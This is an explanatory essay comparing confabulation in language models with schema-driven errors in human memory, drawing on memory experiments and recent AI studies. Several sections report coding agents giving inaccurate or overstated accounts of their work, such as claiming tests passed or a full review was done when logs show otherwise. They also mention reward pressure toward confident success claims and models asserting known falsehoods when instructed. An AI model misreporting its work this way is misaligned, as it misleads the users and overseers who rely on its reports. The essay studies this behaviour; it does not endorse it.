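# Predictable confabulation in language models and how far their statements about themselves can be trusted

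## What confabulation is and what models are asked to testify about

Confabulation is filling a gap with a false or ungrounded account, without intending to deceive. Neurologists introduced the term for patients with damaged memories, and psychologists later extended it to healthy people explaining their own choices. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models sometimes give fluent but false accounts of what they did, why they did it and what state they are in.

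Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a program that misreads dates. The agent later reports that it ran the tests and they all passed. It also reports that it put the fix in the date parser, rather than in the code that calls the parser, because other parts of the program use the parser too. The programmer did not watch the agent work. The whole report may be true, but the agent may also have run the tests before its last edit, or never, and may have come up with the reason only when it wrote the report.

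*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 agent reports from real development sessions with the agents' own logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. The paper also describes a separate set of cases in which users challenged a claim and the agent conceded. In one, an agent had announced "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a summary line, which showed only that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error. In another, an agent had named a single component as the cause of a silent audio player, though none of its observations had isolated that component. Comparing reports with logs can reveal a mismatch but doesn't show how it arose, so 37% is not a rate of confabulation.

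### Confabulation, lies, guesses and errors

According to the philosopher Hirstein's *Introduction* to a collection on confabulation, the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke first used *Konfabulationen* as a technical term in the early 1900s. They meant the false memory reports of patients with what was later called Korsakoff's amnesia. For example, a man who retired twenty years ago might say, when asked about yesterday, that he was at the office doing the year-end inventory. Later writers extended the word to patients with no obvious memory disorder, such as people who deny that they are paralysed and blame arthritis for an arm that will not move.

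Confabulation is often called "honest lying". Hirstein finds this too loose because it includes every ordinary mistake. He also doubts that a claim must be false to count as confabulation, since a patient who names the wrong weekday four times and then happens to name the right one may still be confabulating. He says a person confabulates when she claims something and confidently believes it, although her thought is ill-grounded and she should know this but doesn't.

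In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) shows that the same explanation can be a confabulation or an ordinary error, depending on how the speaker came to give it. She imagines shoppers who each pick the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia saw that pair as brighter and chose it for that reason. She is mistaken about the stockings but correctly reports why she chose them, so she has made an ordinary error. Roberto chose the pair because of its position, without being aware of it, so his explanation is a confabulation. Swati thinks she is being asked for a good reason for her choice rather than its cause, and she gives a reason that does not fit.

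The same distinctions apply to the coding agent's "all tests passed". If a bug made the test program print a false result and the agent copied it correctly, the report is an ordinary error. If the agent writes that the tests "probably pass, though I have not run them", it is guessing and says so. If it ran nothing and wrote "all tests passed" because reports on finished coding jobs usually contain that sentence, it confabulated.

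*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses the word "lie" only for a false answer to a question that the model can answer correctly, given when an instruction or a goal, such as selling a product by any means, favours a false answer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

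Researchers disagree about where lying begins, though. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents and counted guessing, simulating and fabricating documents as deception of the user. In a transcript, much of that conduct would look exactly like confabulation. Rewards make the distinction harder to draw. Yang and colleagues point out that graders who credit confident claims of success may train agents to make them, and an agent can acquire that habit without planning to mislead the user. "Without intent to deceive" is therefore a working assumption about a model, and it is reasonable when no visible instruction or goal would explain the falsehood.

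### Why not "hallucination"?

"Hallucination" is a more common word than "confabulation", but researchers use it very loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

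Psychiatrists object to the word "hallucination" because it means a perception without a stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a language model has no sensory experience to go wrong. It makes things up, which is what the clinical word "confabulation" describes. The US standards institute, NIST, adopted "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) as the official term for confidently stated false content. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer the term, but they consider a model that repeats an error from its training data misinformed rather than confabulating.

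Two narrower technical senses are also in use, and they nearly contradict each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model answers correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation only if it persists across every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try, with no sign of uncertainty. By their definition, the sotorasib error is a "semantic illusion", because the model gives the right answer on another attempt. Either sense would settle by definition how stable confabulations are, whereas the broader sense, an ungrounded account that fills a gap, lets experiments determine their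 stability.

The clinical term "confabulation" can also mislead. It suggests a patient who once remembered something and now sincerely believes a substitute. De Boer and colleagues stress that patients and models are alike in their observable behaviour, since both fill gaps and produce coherent stories. The underlying mechanisms differ, and we can check a model's report against a log without deciding whether the model believes anything. NIST notes that confabulation in a model is a natural result of the design, not the breakdown the term suggests, and that the same process produces both true and false sentences.

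### How a model comes to write "I ran the tests"

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token that could come next. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of writing and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next scores a little higher. The weights stay fixed after training. They combine what the model learned from many texts, but don't contain exact copies of most of them.

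In use, the model has a second source, the context, which is the text it takes as input when producing its next word. For the coding agent, this includes the programmer's request, the agent's own earlier messages, the commands it issued and their output. As the model processes the context, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. These change with the text, while the weights stay the same.

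The result is a new set of scores. Software converts them into probabilities, uses these to draw one token at random, adds it to the context and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring token. The probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If "passed" scores two points above "failed", it is about 7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and about 55 times as likely at 0.5. Because the draw is random, the same question can receive different answers.

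After this training, a model will continue any text in any voice. Developers then train it further on sample dialogues and reward answers that people or automated graders prefer, until it reliably writes as a helpful assistant that uses the word "I". Many models also learn to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before the answer. This text becomes part of the context and influences the text that follows.

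This means the coding agent can arrive at "all tests passed" in two different ways. If the context contains the test program's output, the model can copy the result from it. That output is an exact record of what happened, as is a log of the agent's tool calls kept by another program. But the agent may never have run the tests, or its software may have cut the early part of a long session to save space. The model still has to produce a next token, so it generates one from its weights that fits the end of a coding report. It might write that it has no test result, but it might equally write that the tests passed, in the same words it would use if it had copied the result from the record.

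A model may misreport its work even when it has a record to consult. One agent studied by Yang and colleagues added four task files to an existing six and reported a total of fourteen instead of ten. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either hid the gap or claimed a full review that the agent's context contradicted. Users can at least check such reports against the agent's log.

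### Four kinds of testimony

Testimony is a statement offered to someone as a reason to believe what it says. A self-report is any statement by a model about its own actions, reasons, knowledge or inner states. Models give testimony about the world, their own past actions, their reasons and their inner states. Different evidence could support or refute each kind.

Testimony about the world includes claims about what a drug targets or how a software tool behaves. It can rest on the weights or on a document in the context, and a reader can check it elsewhere. Requests for sources are harder to classify. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) had the model LLaMA-2 describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then asked it to cite a source for the description. It named an article that does not exist. The request was partly about the literature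 and partly about where the model's own words had come from, and the model had no record of where they had come from.

A model's claims about its past actions can usually be checked against a record. If it says "I ran the tests" and "they passed", the log shows whether both are true. No log can support claims about a past that never happened. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) had users share a personal experience and invite the model to respond in kind. On about 40% of turns, a reasoning model invented a life story, with claims like having grown up around elderly people.

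The agent's reason for choosing the parser is harder to check. Any chain of thought records what the model wrote before it acted, but that may not be what determined the choice. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that a model asked for an explanation returns probable text without access to the causes it describes. This argument is based on how models work, and it needs testing case by case. One way is a counterfactual test, which changes the supposed cause and checks whether the behaviour changes. Here, a tester could remove the other code that uses the parser and see whether the agent still puts its fix in the parser.

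Statements about inner states, such as "I am confident in this fix" or "I thought this was an exercise", can't be checked against a written record. The nearest thing to compare them with is the model's activations. In a June 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic described asking Claude Mythos 5, at the end of a session, how likely it was that the session had been an artificial evaluation. The researchers compared the answers with two different readings of the model's activations, and the measures agreed only weakly. Any of them could be wrong. Anthropic also notes that the model may have reached its conclusion only because someone asked.

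### Prediction and use

An outsider may be able to predict some of what a confabulation will contain. In people, the content often follows schemas, which are stored general knowledge of how things of a kind usually go, and *Confabulation* (2024) describes a similar tendency in models to work scanty information into a consistent story. Coding agents offer some early evidence, at least about the direction of error. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine of the builders' final reports, and all nine claimed completion. Of the 339 conceded claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 69% overstated success, but this figure probably exaggerates the tendency because users have more reason to challenge a false success than a false failure. Knowing that agents tend to overstate success is also not enough to predict which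 test an agent skipped or which reason it will give.

Predictability could easily make a model's testimony less useful. If an agent ends nearly every job with "all tests passed", the programmer learns almost nothing from reading it, because they could have predicted it. But predictability could also help. A programmer who knows what agents tend to write out of habit knows which part of the log to check first, and may reasonably pay more attention when an agent reports something outside that habit, such as a test that still fails.

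## How human memory fills gaps from schemas

Human memory is reconstructive. A person recalls an event by combining the trace, which is what the mind has kept of the event, with details supplied by schemas. People from the same culture share many schemas, so psychologists can often predict which false details participants in a memory experiment will add.

### Bartlett's ghost story

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made this idea famous in *Remembering* (1932). He had English readers study "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale, and then write it out from memory several times, at increasing intervals. In the tale, a young man joins warriors going upriver by canoe to fight. In the ending, reprinted in DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts*, he hears a warrior say during the battle that he, the young man, has been hit. He doesn't feel sick, and he concludes that his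 companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

DePaul University also reprints what one reader wrote 20 hours later. The canoe has become a boat. Somebody is injured, and there is a cry that the enemy are ghosts. The young man therefore no longer travels with ghosts or receives a wound he can't feel. He still dies at dawn, but now while telling his story. Most of these changes replace something strange with something easier for an English reader to follow.

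Bartlett published sample recalls like this one but no totals, and for decades nobody managed to replicate his results. *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* (Wheeler and Roediger, 1992) traced conflicting findings mainly to timing. People tend to improve when they recall the same material several times at short intervals, but they forget when the intervals are long. *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (Bergman and Roediger, 1999) then followed Bartlett's procedure closely, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and, where possible, six months. Over time, participants remembered less of the story and distorted a growing proportion of what they did remember. At long delays they also added statements that weren't in the story.

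According to Brewer and Nakamura's *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, Bartlett believed that schemas were real, unconscious mental processes. Later psychologists described particular schemas in more detail. Bower and two colleagues (1979) studied scripts, which are schemas for routine events such as eating in a restaurant. When a text presented some of the steps out of order, readers tended to recall them in the usual order.

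### Missing books and misplaced pans

In 1981 the psychologists William Brewer and James Treyens asked each participant to wait for about half a minute in a graduate student's office, then took them to another room and asked what the office contained. The participants hadn't expected a memory test. Of the 30 who wrote down what they remembered, 29 listed the desk and the chair. Nine listed books, although the office had none.

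In that experiment, people remembered an object better the more strongly they expected to see it in an office. Other researchers found the reverse. Lampinen, Copeland and Neuschatz (*Recollections of things schematic*, 2001) also used a graduate student's office, but asked people whether they "remembered" each object, meaning they could mentally relive seeing it, or only "knew" it had been there. People were especially likely to say they "remembered" unusual objects. After 48 hours, however, they also said this much more often about objects they had never seen.

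Quent and colleagues (2022) suggest that a U-shaped relationship could reconcile these results, with people remembering very expected and very unexpected things best. They tested this in a virtual kitchen, where a kettle might appear on the counter, on a table or on top of a trash can. If they are right, memory is least reliable for details that neither fit the schema nor clearly violate it.

People who remember an odd detail can still get part of it wrong, though. In *Out of place, out of mind*, Lew and Howe showed people familiar objects in unexpected places, such as a pan on a stool. People recalled these objects better than ones in their usual places. But when asked where the objects had been, they tended to put them where such things normally go, such as the pan on the stove.

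### The word that nobody said

The expected error is easier to define exactly for a list of words than for a story or an office. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, revived a neglected 1959 experiment by the psychologist James Deese. Deese wrote 36 lists of 12 words, each built around a word he left out. One list contained "thread", "pin", "sewing", "thimble" and "haystack", but not "needle". People often recalled the missing word when they tried to repeat the list.

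Deese wanted to know why some lists produced this error and others didn't. He asked people who had never taken the memory test what each word on a list made them think of. The more often a list's words made them think of the missing word, the more often test-takers falsely recalled it after hearing the list (a correlation of 0.87). A list built around "butterfly" produced no false recalls, because its words rarely make people think of butterflies. Deese could therefore predict how often a particular error would occur, but not which people would make it.

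Roediger and McDermott read six lists, most of them among Deese's most effective, to 36 students and told them not to guess. The students recalled the missing word on 40% of the lists and wrote down some other wrong word on 14%, so their errors were concentrated on one predictable word. In a later test, they said they had heard 86% of the words on the lists, 84% of the missing words and 2% of unrelated words.

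In a second experiment, with longer lists, 30 students recalled the missing word on 55% of the lists, compared with 47% for words that really were in the middle of the list. Trying to recall a list also made the false memory more vivid. When students later recognised a missing word, 72% of the time they said they could remember hearing it if they had tried to recall that list, compared with 53% if they had done arithmetic instead.

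In studies reviewed by Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011), people recalled fewer of the real words as time passed, but recalled the missing word as often as before or more often. *Bartlett revisited* compared people who recalled a list several times with chains of people who each learned the previous person's version. The chains lost many of the real words but kept producing the missing ones, which therefore made up a growing share of the list.

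### Leading questions and bank robberies

The wording of a question can also change what people report. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Only the verb in the question varied. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 miles an hour on average. The average was 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The actual speed had little effect on their estimates, which averaged 37.7 for a crash at 20 miles an hour, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two crashes at 40.

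These students may simply have been unsure and taken a hint from the verb. To find out whether the verb also changed their memory of the accident, Loftus and Palmer showed another film to 150 students. They asked 50 of them about the cars' speed using "smashed", asked another 50 using "hit", and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later, they asked all the students, "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none. Sixteen students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group not asked about speed. Among students who had given similar speed estimates, "smashed" still raised the proportion saying yes by about 12 percentage points on average.

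Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people saw and what they later learned from the question had merged into one memory. But a false answer doesn't prove that the original memory has changed. Loftus and Hoffman (*Misinformation and Memory*, 1989) concluded that in most experiments with misleading information, people give wrong answers largely because they accept what they were told. They thought damage to the original memory plays some role and pure guessing little or none.

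Some witnesses misremember an event because it was unclear, even when nobody asks them a misleading question. Tuckey and Brewer (2002) studied how people's schema for a crime affects their recall in *The influence of schemas, stimulus ambiguity, and interview schedule on eyewitness memory*. *Overview of Variables Known to Affect Eyewitness Testimony*, an Australian legal text, describes their film of two people robbing a bank. In the ambiguous version, a robber points a bag as though it contains a gun, while in another he holds it by his side. People who saw the ambiguous version were more likely to report seeing a gun. In general, ambiguity led witnesses to add more details that fit the schema and to say more often that they consciously remembered things that hadn't happened.

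In *How schemas affect eyewitness memory over repeated retrieval attempts* (2003), Tuckey and Brewer first established what people expect in a bank robbery. They then interviewed witnesses two to four times, after delays of three days to 12 weeks. Witnesses stayed relatively accurate about details that fit or contradicted the schema, but did worse on details unrelated to it. The number of false details that fit the schema did not increase from one interview to the next. Repeated questioning therefore doesn't always increase false memories, though repeated tests with word lists often do.

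### Memory as a weighted average

In 1991 the psychologist Janellen Huttenlocher and her colleagues put this idea into mathematical form. Their model applies to quantities such as size or position. It treats the remembered value *R* as a weighted average of the trace *T* and the mean *C* of the category that the thing belongs to:

*R* = *wT* + (1 − *w*)*C*

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliable the trace is. If *s* is the spread of the category and *n* is the noise in the trace, both measured as standard deviations, the best weight is

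*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *n*²)

When the trace is precise, *n* is small and *w* is close to 1, so the person relies mostly on what they saw. As the trace gets noisier, *w* falls and the category mean matters more.

Suppose a witness believes that men are 178 cm tall on average, with a standard deviation of 7 cm. The witness sees one man who is 190 cm tall and another who is 166 cm. Here is how the witness's average answer changes as the trace of each man's height gets noisier:

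| Noise in the trace | Weight on the trace | Average answer for the 190 cm man | Average answer for the 166 cm man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 cm | 0.8 | 187.6 cm | 168.4 cm |
| 7 cm | 0.5 | 184.0 cm | 172.0 cm |
| 14 cm | 0.2 | 180.4 cm | 175.6 cm |

The witness remembers the tall man as shorter than he was and the short man as taller. Anyone who knows the witness's category mean can predict both errors, and can predict that they will grow as the memory trace gets noisier. But the witness's answers also become less useful. The two men differ in height by 24 cm, but with the noisiest trace the average answers differ by less than 5 cm.

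The model offers a natural explanation of Loftus and Palmer's first experiment. On this reading, the students had only a weak trace of the cars' speed, so the true speed had little effect on their answers, and the word "smashed" suggested a category of accidents with a higher mean speed. Loftus and Palmer didn't test this model, however, and a simple average can't explain why people often remember unusual objects so well. That requires an extra assumption, for instance that surprising things attract attention and leave stronger traces.

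### When schemas make memory better

Relying on the category mean makes individual answers less faithful to the trace but usually more accurate. If the witness in the example relied only on the noisiest trace, the typical error (the root mean square) over many men would be 14 cm. The weighted average would reduce it to about 6 cm, provided the witness is right about how men's heights vary.

Experiments on false memory hide the benefit of guessing from schemas because, as Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) point out, they typically leave out the item people most expect. Someone who doesn't clearly remember an office's shelves and guesses that they held books will be right about most offices, but Brewer and Treyens used an office with no books on its shelves.

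Schemas can also help people understand and remember things. In an experiment described in the legal text on eyewitness testimony, people listened to a vague passage about sorting things into piles. Those who knew in advance that it was about washing clothes understood it and recalled it well, while the others remembered little.

Even in experiments that produce false memories, many participants answer correctly. Of the 50 students in Loftus and Palmer's "smashed" group, 34 correctly said they had seen no broken glass. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) argues that Bartlett's experiments don't show memory to be inherently unreliable, despite some of his own sweeping statements. Bartlett also described remarkably detailed and accurate recall, and tried to explain it with the same theory of schemas. These experiments show which errors people tend to make when their memory fails. The error rates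 come from material designed to cause errors, so they don't measure how often people misremember in everyday life.

### Why false memories feel real

People usually don't notice when they fill a gap in memory from a schema. Psychologists explain this through source monitoring, which is how people judge whether they saw something, heard about it, inferred it or imagined it. According to Marcia Johnson and her colleagues, who developed the theory, memories don't include reliable information about their origin, so people judge it from the qualities of the memory. Vivid sights and sounds suggest a real event, while a memory of working something out suggests a thought. These judgements are often right, but a vivid thought can be mistaken for something that happened.

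Roediger and McDermott thought this might explain their results. A student who hears "bed", "rest" and "awake" may think of "sleep". Later, she remembers thinking of the word and wrongly concludes that she heard it. Students often said they remembered hearing the word, which suggests that they had consciously thought of it while listening. If it had only become familiar, without their consciously thinking of it, they should mostly have said that they knew it was on the list but didn't remember hearing it.

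In later experiments, warning people about the effect before they heard the lists reduced their errors, but warning them just before the memory test did not. By then, they seem to have had too little information left to tell the words they had heard from the words they had thought of.

People's confidence can still be informative, but it rules out some errors better than others. In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, students were sure they had heard 75% of the real words they were tested on and almost none of the unrelated words. But they were also sure they had heard 58% of the missing words that fit the lists. A student's certainty therefore made a random error very unlikely, but it was only about 1.3 times as common for real words as for these missing words.

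### Misremembering or confabulation?

These ordinary errors may have little in common with some of the false stories that neurological patients tell. In 1987 the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman distinguished two kinds of confabulation. Provoked confabulations are brief errors that people make when a question tests their memory. Spontaneous confabulations come without prompting, and can be persistent and bizarre. Kopelman found that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease recalled a story with errors similar to those of healthy people who had waited much longer to recall it. He concluded that provoked confabulation may be a normal response to a weak memory, whereas the spontaneous kind may require damage to the frontal lobes as well as amnesia. The ordinary errors resemble the provoked kind, since a researcher always asked for a memory.

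Philosophers disagree about whether one explanation should cover all these errors. Constructivists such as Felipe De Brigard and Kourken Michaelian hold that memory's function is to construct plausible representations of the past. On this view, a memory system that works well will sometimes produce false details. This makes it hard to explain what has gone wrong in a patient whose confabulations are also plausible.

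In *Misremembering* (2016), the philosopher Sarah Robins proposed separating misremembering from confabulation. In her account, a person who misremembers has kept some information about the event and makes the error because of it. The student who falsely recalls "sleep" does so because she remembers other words on the list. When a person confabulates, Robins argues, what they say has no such connection to the event it seems to describe. Michaelian instead distinguishes the two by the process that produced the memory. For him, misremembering is an inaccurate result of a reliable process, while confabulation comes from an unreliable one.

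The broad sense of confabulation includes both of Robins's categories, but her distinction matters to anyone who relies on testimony. A student who falsely recalls "sleep" has still told us something true about the topic of the list. If a coding agent has read most of a program's files and makes up the contents of the last one, its report may still describe the program fairly well. If it has read none of them, an equally plausible report describes only what such programs are usually like.

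### What to test in language models

If language models fill gaps as people do, an agent without a record of its work should describe how such work usually goes. A researcher could test this much as Deese did, by giving outsiders only the task and asking what an agent would probably report. If the agent fills gaps from schemas, the outsiders' answers should predict the false details in its report. Researchers have already given the word lists to language models.

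The effect of a fading memory is harder to reproduce in a model. People forget a film gradually, but text in a model's context stays there in full unless the software cuts it. Researchers would therefore have to remove different amounts of the record, or ask about facts that appeared more or less often in the training data. Either method could show whether a model's answers become more typical as it has less information.

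To test the effect of wording, a researcher could ask an agent that ran no tests either "Did any tests fail?" or "Which tests failed?" Adapting Loftus and Palmer's follow-up question would take more care, because their students reported broken glass a week later, when the word "smashed" was no longer in front of them. A model can still read the earlier question while it stays in the context, so a later false answer wouldn't show that the question had changed anything the model had stored.

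Tests of a model's confidence should compare true statements with typical false details, because a model might sound less sure of random falsehoods than of the truth and still be just as sure of typical errors. The same problem could affect a model's explanations of its own behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using general ideas about what causes behaviour. In later experiments on choice blindness, people confidently justified choices they hadn't made.

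These tests also need some unusual events. If every session in an experiment goes as expected, a model that reads the record and a model that relies on a schema will write much the same report. A researcher could make one test fail for a strange reason, such as a clock set to the wrong year, and then check the model's report. The model might describe the failure correctly, leave it out, or, as people did with the pan, report that something odd happened but give it a more ordinary cause.

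## Whether language models fill gaps in the same way

Language models rarely make the mistake that many people make on the word-list test, because they can usually reread the list. They fill gaps more like people do when the text they are given is damaged, or when they have no text to consult and must answer from their weights.

### Word lists that a model can reread

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six open models 12 lists of related words, each with its central word missing. They then asked, one message at a time, whether each of 168 words had been on the lists, which stayed in the context. The three larger models rejected 98.9% to 100% of the missing central words. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of lists, people accepted 70% of the missing words.

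Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, found an effect similar in size to the previous study's. They seem to reach the opposite conclusion mainly because they describe the effect differently. They tested GPT-4.1 with 120 words from eight lists and called the results highly consistent with the human effect. The model accepted 11.4% of the missing words and 5.3% of unrelated words, so the themes of the lists can explain a difference of only about 6 percentage points, compared with 82 points among Roediger and McDermott's students. Two small open models accepted no missing words at all.

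| Who took the test | Unrelated words accepted | Missing words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Roediger and McDermott's students | 2% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2 7B accepted the most missing words, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so its errors did not depend on the lists' themes. Gemma 2 9B came closest to the human pattern, though its error rate was only about a quarter of the students'.

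### The same error in a store of meanings

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) produced the human error with an embedding model, without asking a language model anything. An embedding model turns a text into a vector (a long row of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For each of 24 word lists, they counted a word as "remembered" if its vector was similar enough to those of the words on the list. They set the cut-off at a level that rejected every unrelated word. The system still accepted 14 of the 24 missing words (58.3%), close to the 55% that they cite for people.

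In *The Price of Meaning* (2026), the same group explains why a different cut-off can't solve the problem. Suppose the vector for "sleep" is a weighted average of the vectors for "bed", "rest" and the other words on its list. Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, and an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. Any cut-off low enough to let in every word on the list therefore lets in "sleep" too.

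The proof also covers a missing word that is a small distance *δ* from such an average. If every word on the list scores at least *m* above the cut-off, the missing word also passes whenever *δ* is smaller than *m*. For example, if the cut-off is 0.80, every list word scores at least 0.86, and "sleep" is 0.02 from the average, then "sleep" scores at least 0.84 and passes. In the experiment, the cut-off excluded ten missing words, but only because it was strict enough to exclude, or nearly exclude, some of the words on their lists too.

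The close match with the human error rate depends on which embedding model and which human test are compared. A second embedding model accepted only 20.8% of the missing words. The embedding test is also more like recognition than recall, and Roediger and McDermott's students recognised far more missing words than they recalled.

A store of vectors can make this error while a language model avoids it. The store has only vectors, which make a word that fits the theme look like a word from the list. A language model computes similar vectors internally, but its context also contains the exact words, whereas people have no exact copy of the list to check. *The Price of Meaning* tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. Inside the model, theme words missing from the lists were indistinguishable from words on them, yet it correctly answered "no" to every one.

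Having the text in its context doesn't help a model that can't find the relevant part. In the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B retrieved facts from its context almost perfectly when they appeared alongside fewer than 100 similar facts, and almost never when there were more than 200. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 980 pairs of made-up objects and locations, then asked about these pairs and about new combinations of the same names. The model wrongly accepted 16.9% of the new combinations when each name had appeared in one pair, and 52.5% when each had appeared in 20. It recognised at least 97% of the real pairs in both cases.

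In these errors, the model confused things that had appeared separately. The errors don't come from a schema, since the names were invented and nothing about them was typical. Similarly, a coding agent with a long log could report that it ran a test on one file when it had run that test only on other files.

### Sentences with damaged grammar

Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models*, left the text in the context but made it harder to read. They gave five open models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", and asked whom the pronoun referred to. The right answer fits a gender stereotype in half the sentences and contradicts one in the other half. The researchers then added grammar and spelling mistakes typical of English learners,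 leaving the occupations and the pronoun unchanged.

When about 30% of the words had mistakes, the models lost 3.5 to 5.8 percentage points of accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype and 8.7 to 11.3 points on sentences that contradict it. Learners usually make mistakes in 10% to 20% of their words. At 20%, the models lost about 3 points on sentences that fit the stereotype and 6 to 7 points on sentences that contradict it.

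One model, Mistral 3.2 24B, correctly said that "him" meant the housekeeper in all ten answers about the clean sentence. After the researchers added mistakes to the sentence, it chose the carpenter in eight of ten answers, and in one of these it explained that housekeepers are typically female and carpenters male. It answered correctly when the sentence had the same mistakes but used "her".

This is roughly what the weighted-average model of human memory predicts, since a category should matter more as the evidence gets noisier. But the models also lost points on sentences that fit the stereotypes, which wouldn't have happened if they had only fallen back on stereotypes. These losses were similar to those on questions where stereotypes couldn't help, which reached 4.6 points, so they probably reflect ordinary confusion. The stereotypes account for the additional 3 to 6 points lost on sentences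 that didn't fit them.

Marcuzzi and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on a different set of sentences with such mistakes. After this training, the mistakes no longer made the model more biased on a second test of stereotypes. This supports the idea that it had relied on stereotypes because it had trouble reading the text. The researchers inserted all the mistakes by rule and tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller in today's leading models.

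### Answering without the fact

The models could still have found the answer in the damaged sentences, but often a model has no text to read and must rely on its weights. *The Price of Meaning* also tested Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions with no text to consult. The model had earlier rejected every missing word, but here it gave an answer of the right category with the wrong details 69% of the time, by the paper's loose test. *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, a small student project by Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, found that Llama 3.1 8B confabulated more often when it couldn't see the earlier conversation.

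In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues explain why models often fill gaps instead of saying "I don't know." Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. They argue that if a fifth of such facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

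Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests reward guessing. They typically give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, and nothing by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead costs *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns on average

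*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The scoring explains why training favours guesses, but models do abstain on some questions. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, traces what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers. The researchers found features, which are patterns in the model's activations, that lead it to say it can't answer. These are active by default, but features for familiar names switch them off. Haiku named Michael Jordan's sport but said it didn't know about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. When the researchers artificially turned on the features for familiar names, Haiku said that Batkin played chess.

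This mechanism can fail when a model can recognize a name but can't recall the fact it was asked for. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. People can make a similar mistake in the word-list test when they take a word's familiarity as a sign that they heard it.

*The Character of Confabulation* applies Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation to 200 trivia answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model that can write a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, the model declined to answer 69% of the time. With one, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them. The study classed its answers to 29% of the questions as spontaneous confabulation, meaning confident and elaborate, and 37% as provoked, meaning wrong but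 briefer.

These labels don't match Kopelman's distinction very well. Every answer followed a question, so by his definition all of these confabulations were provoked. The study does show that the same model can decline to answer or confabulate, depending on how it is set up.

The results also illustrate the scoring problem. The chain of thought raised accuracy from 3% to 17%, which most tests would count as an improvement. But if a test subtracted one point for each wrong answer, the model would score −25 or higher per 100 questions without a chain of thought and −49 or lower with one.

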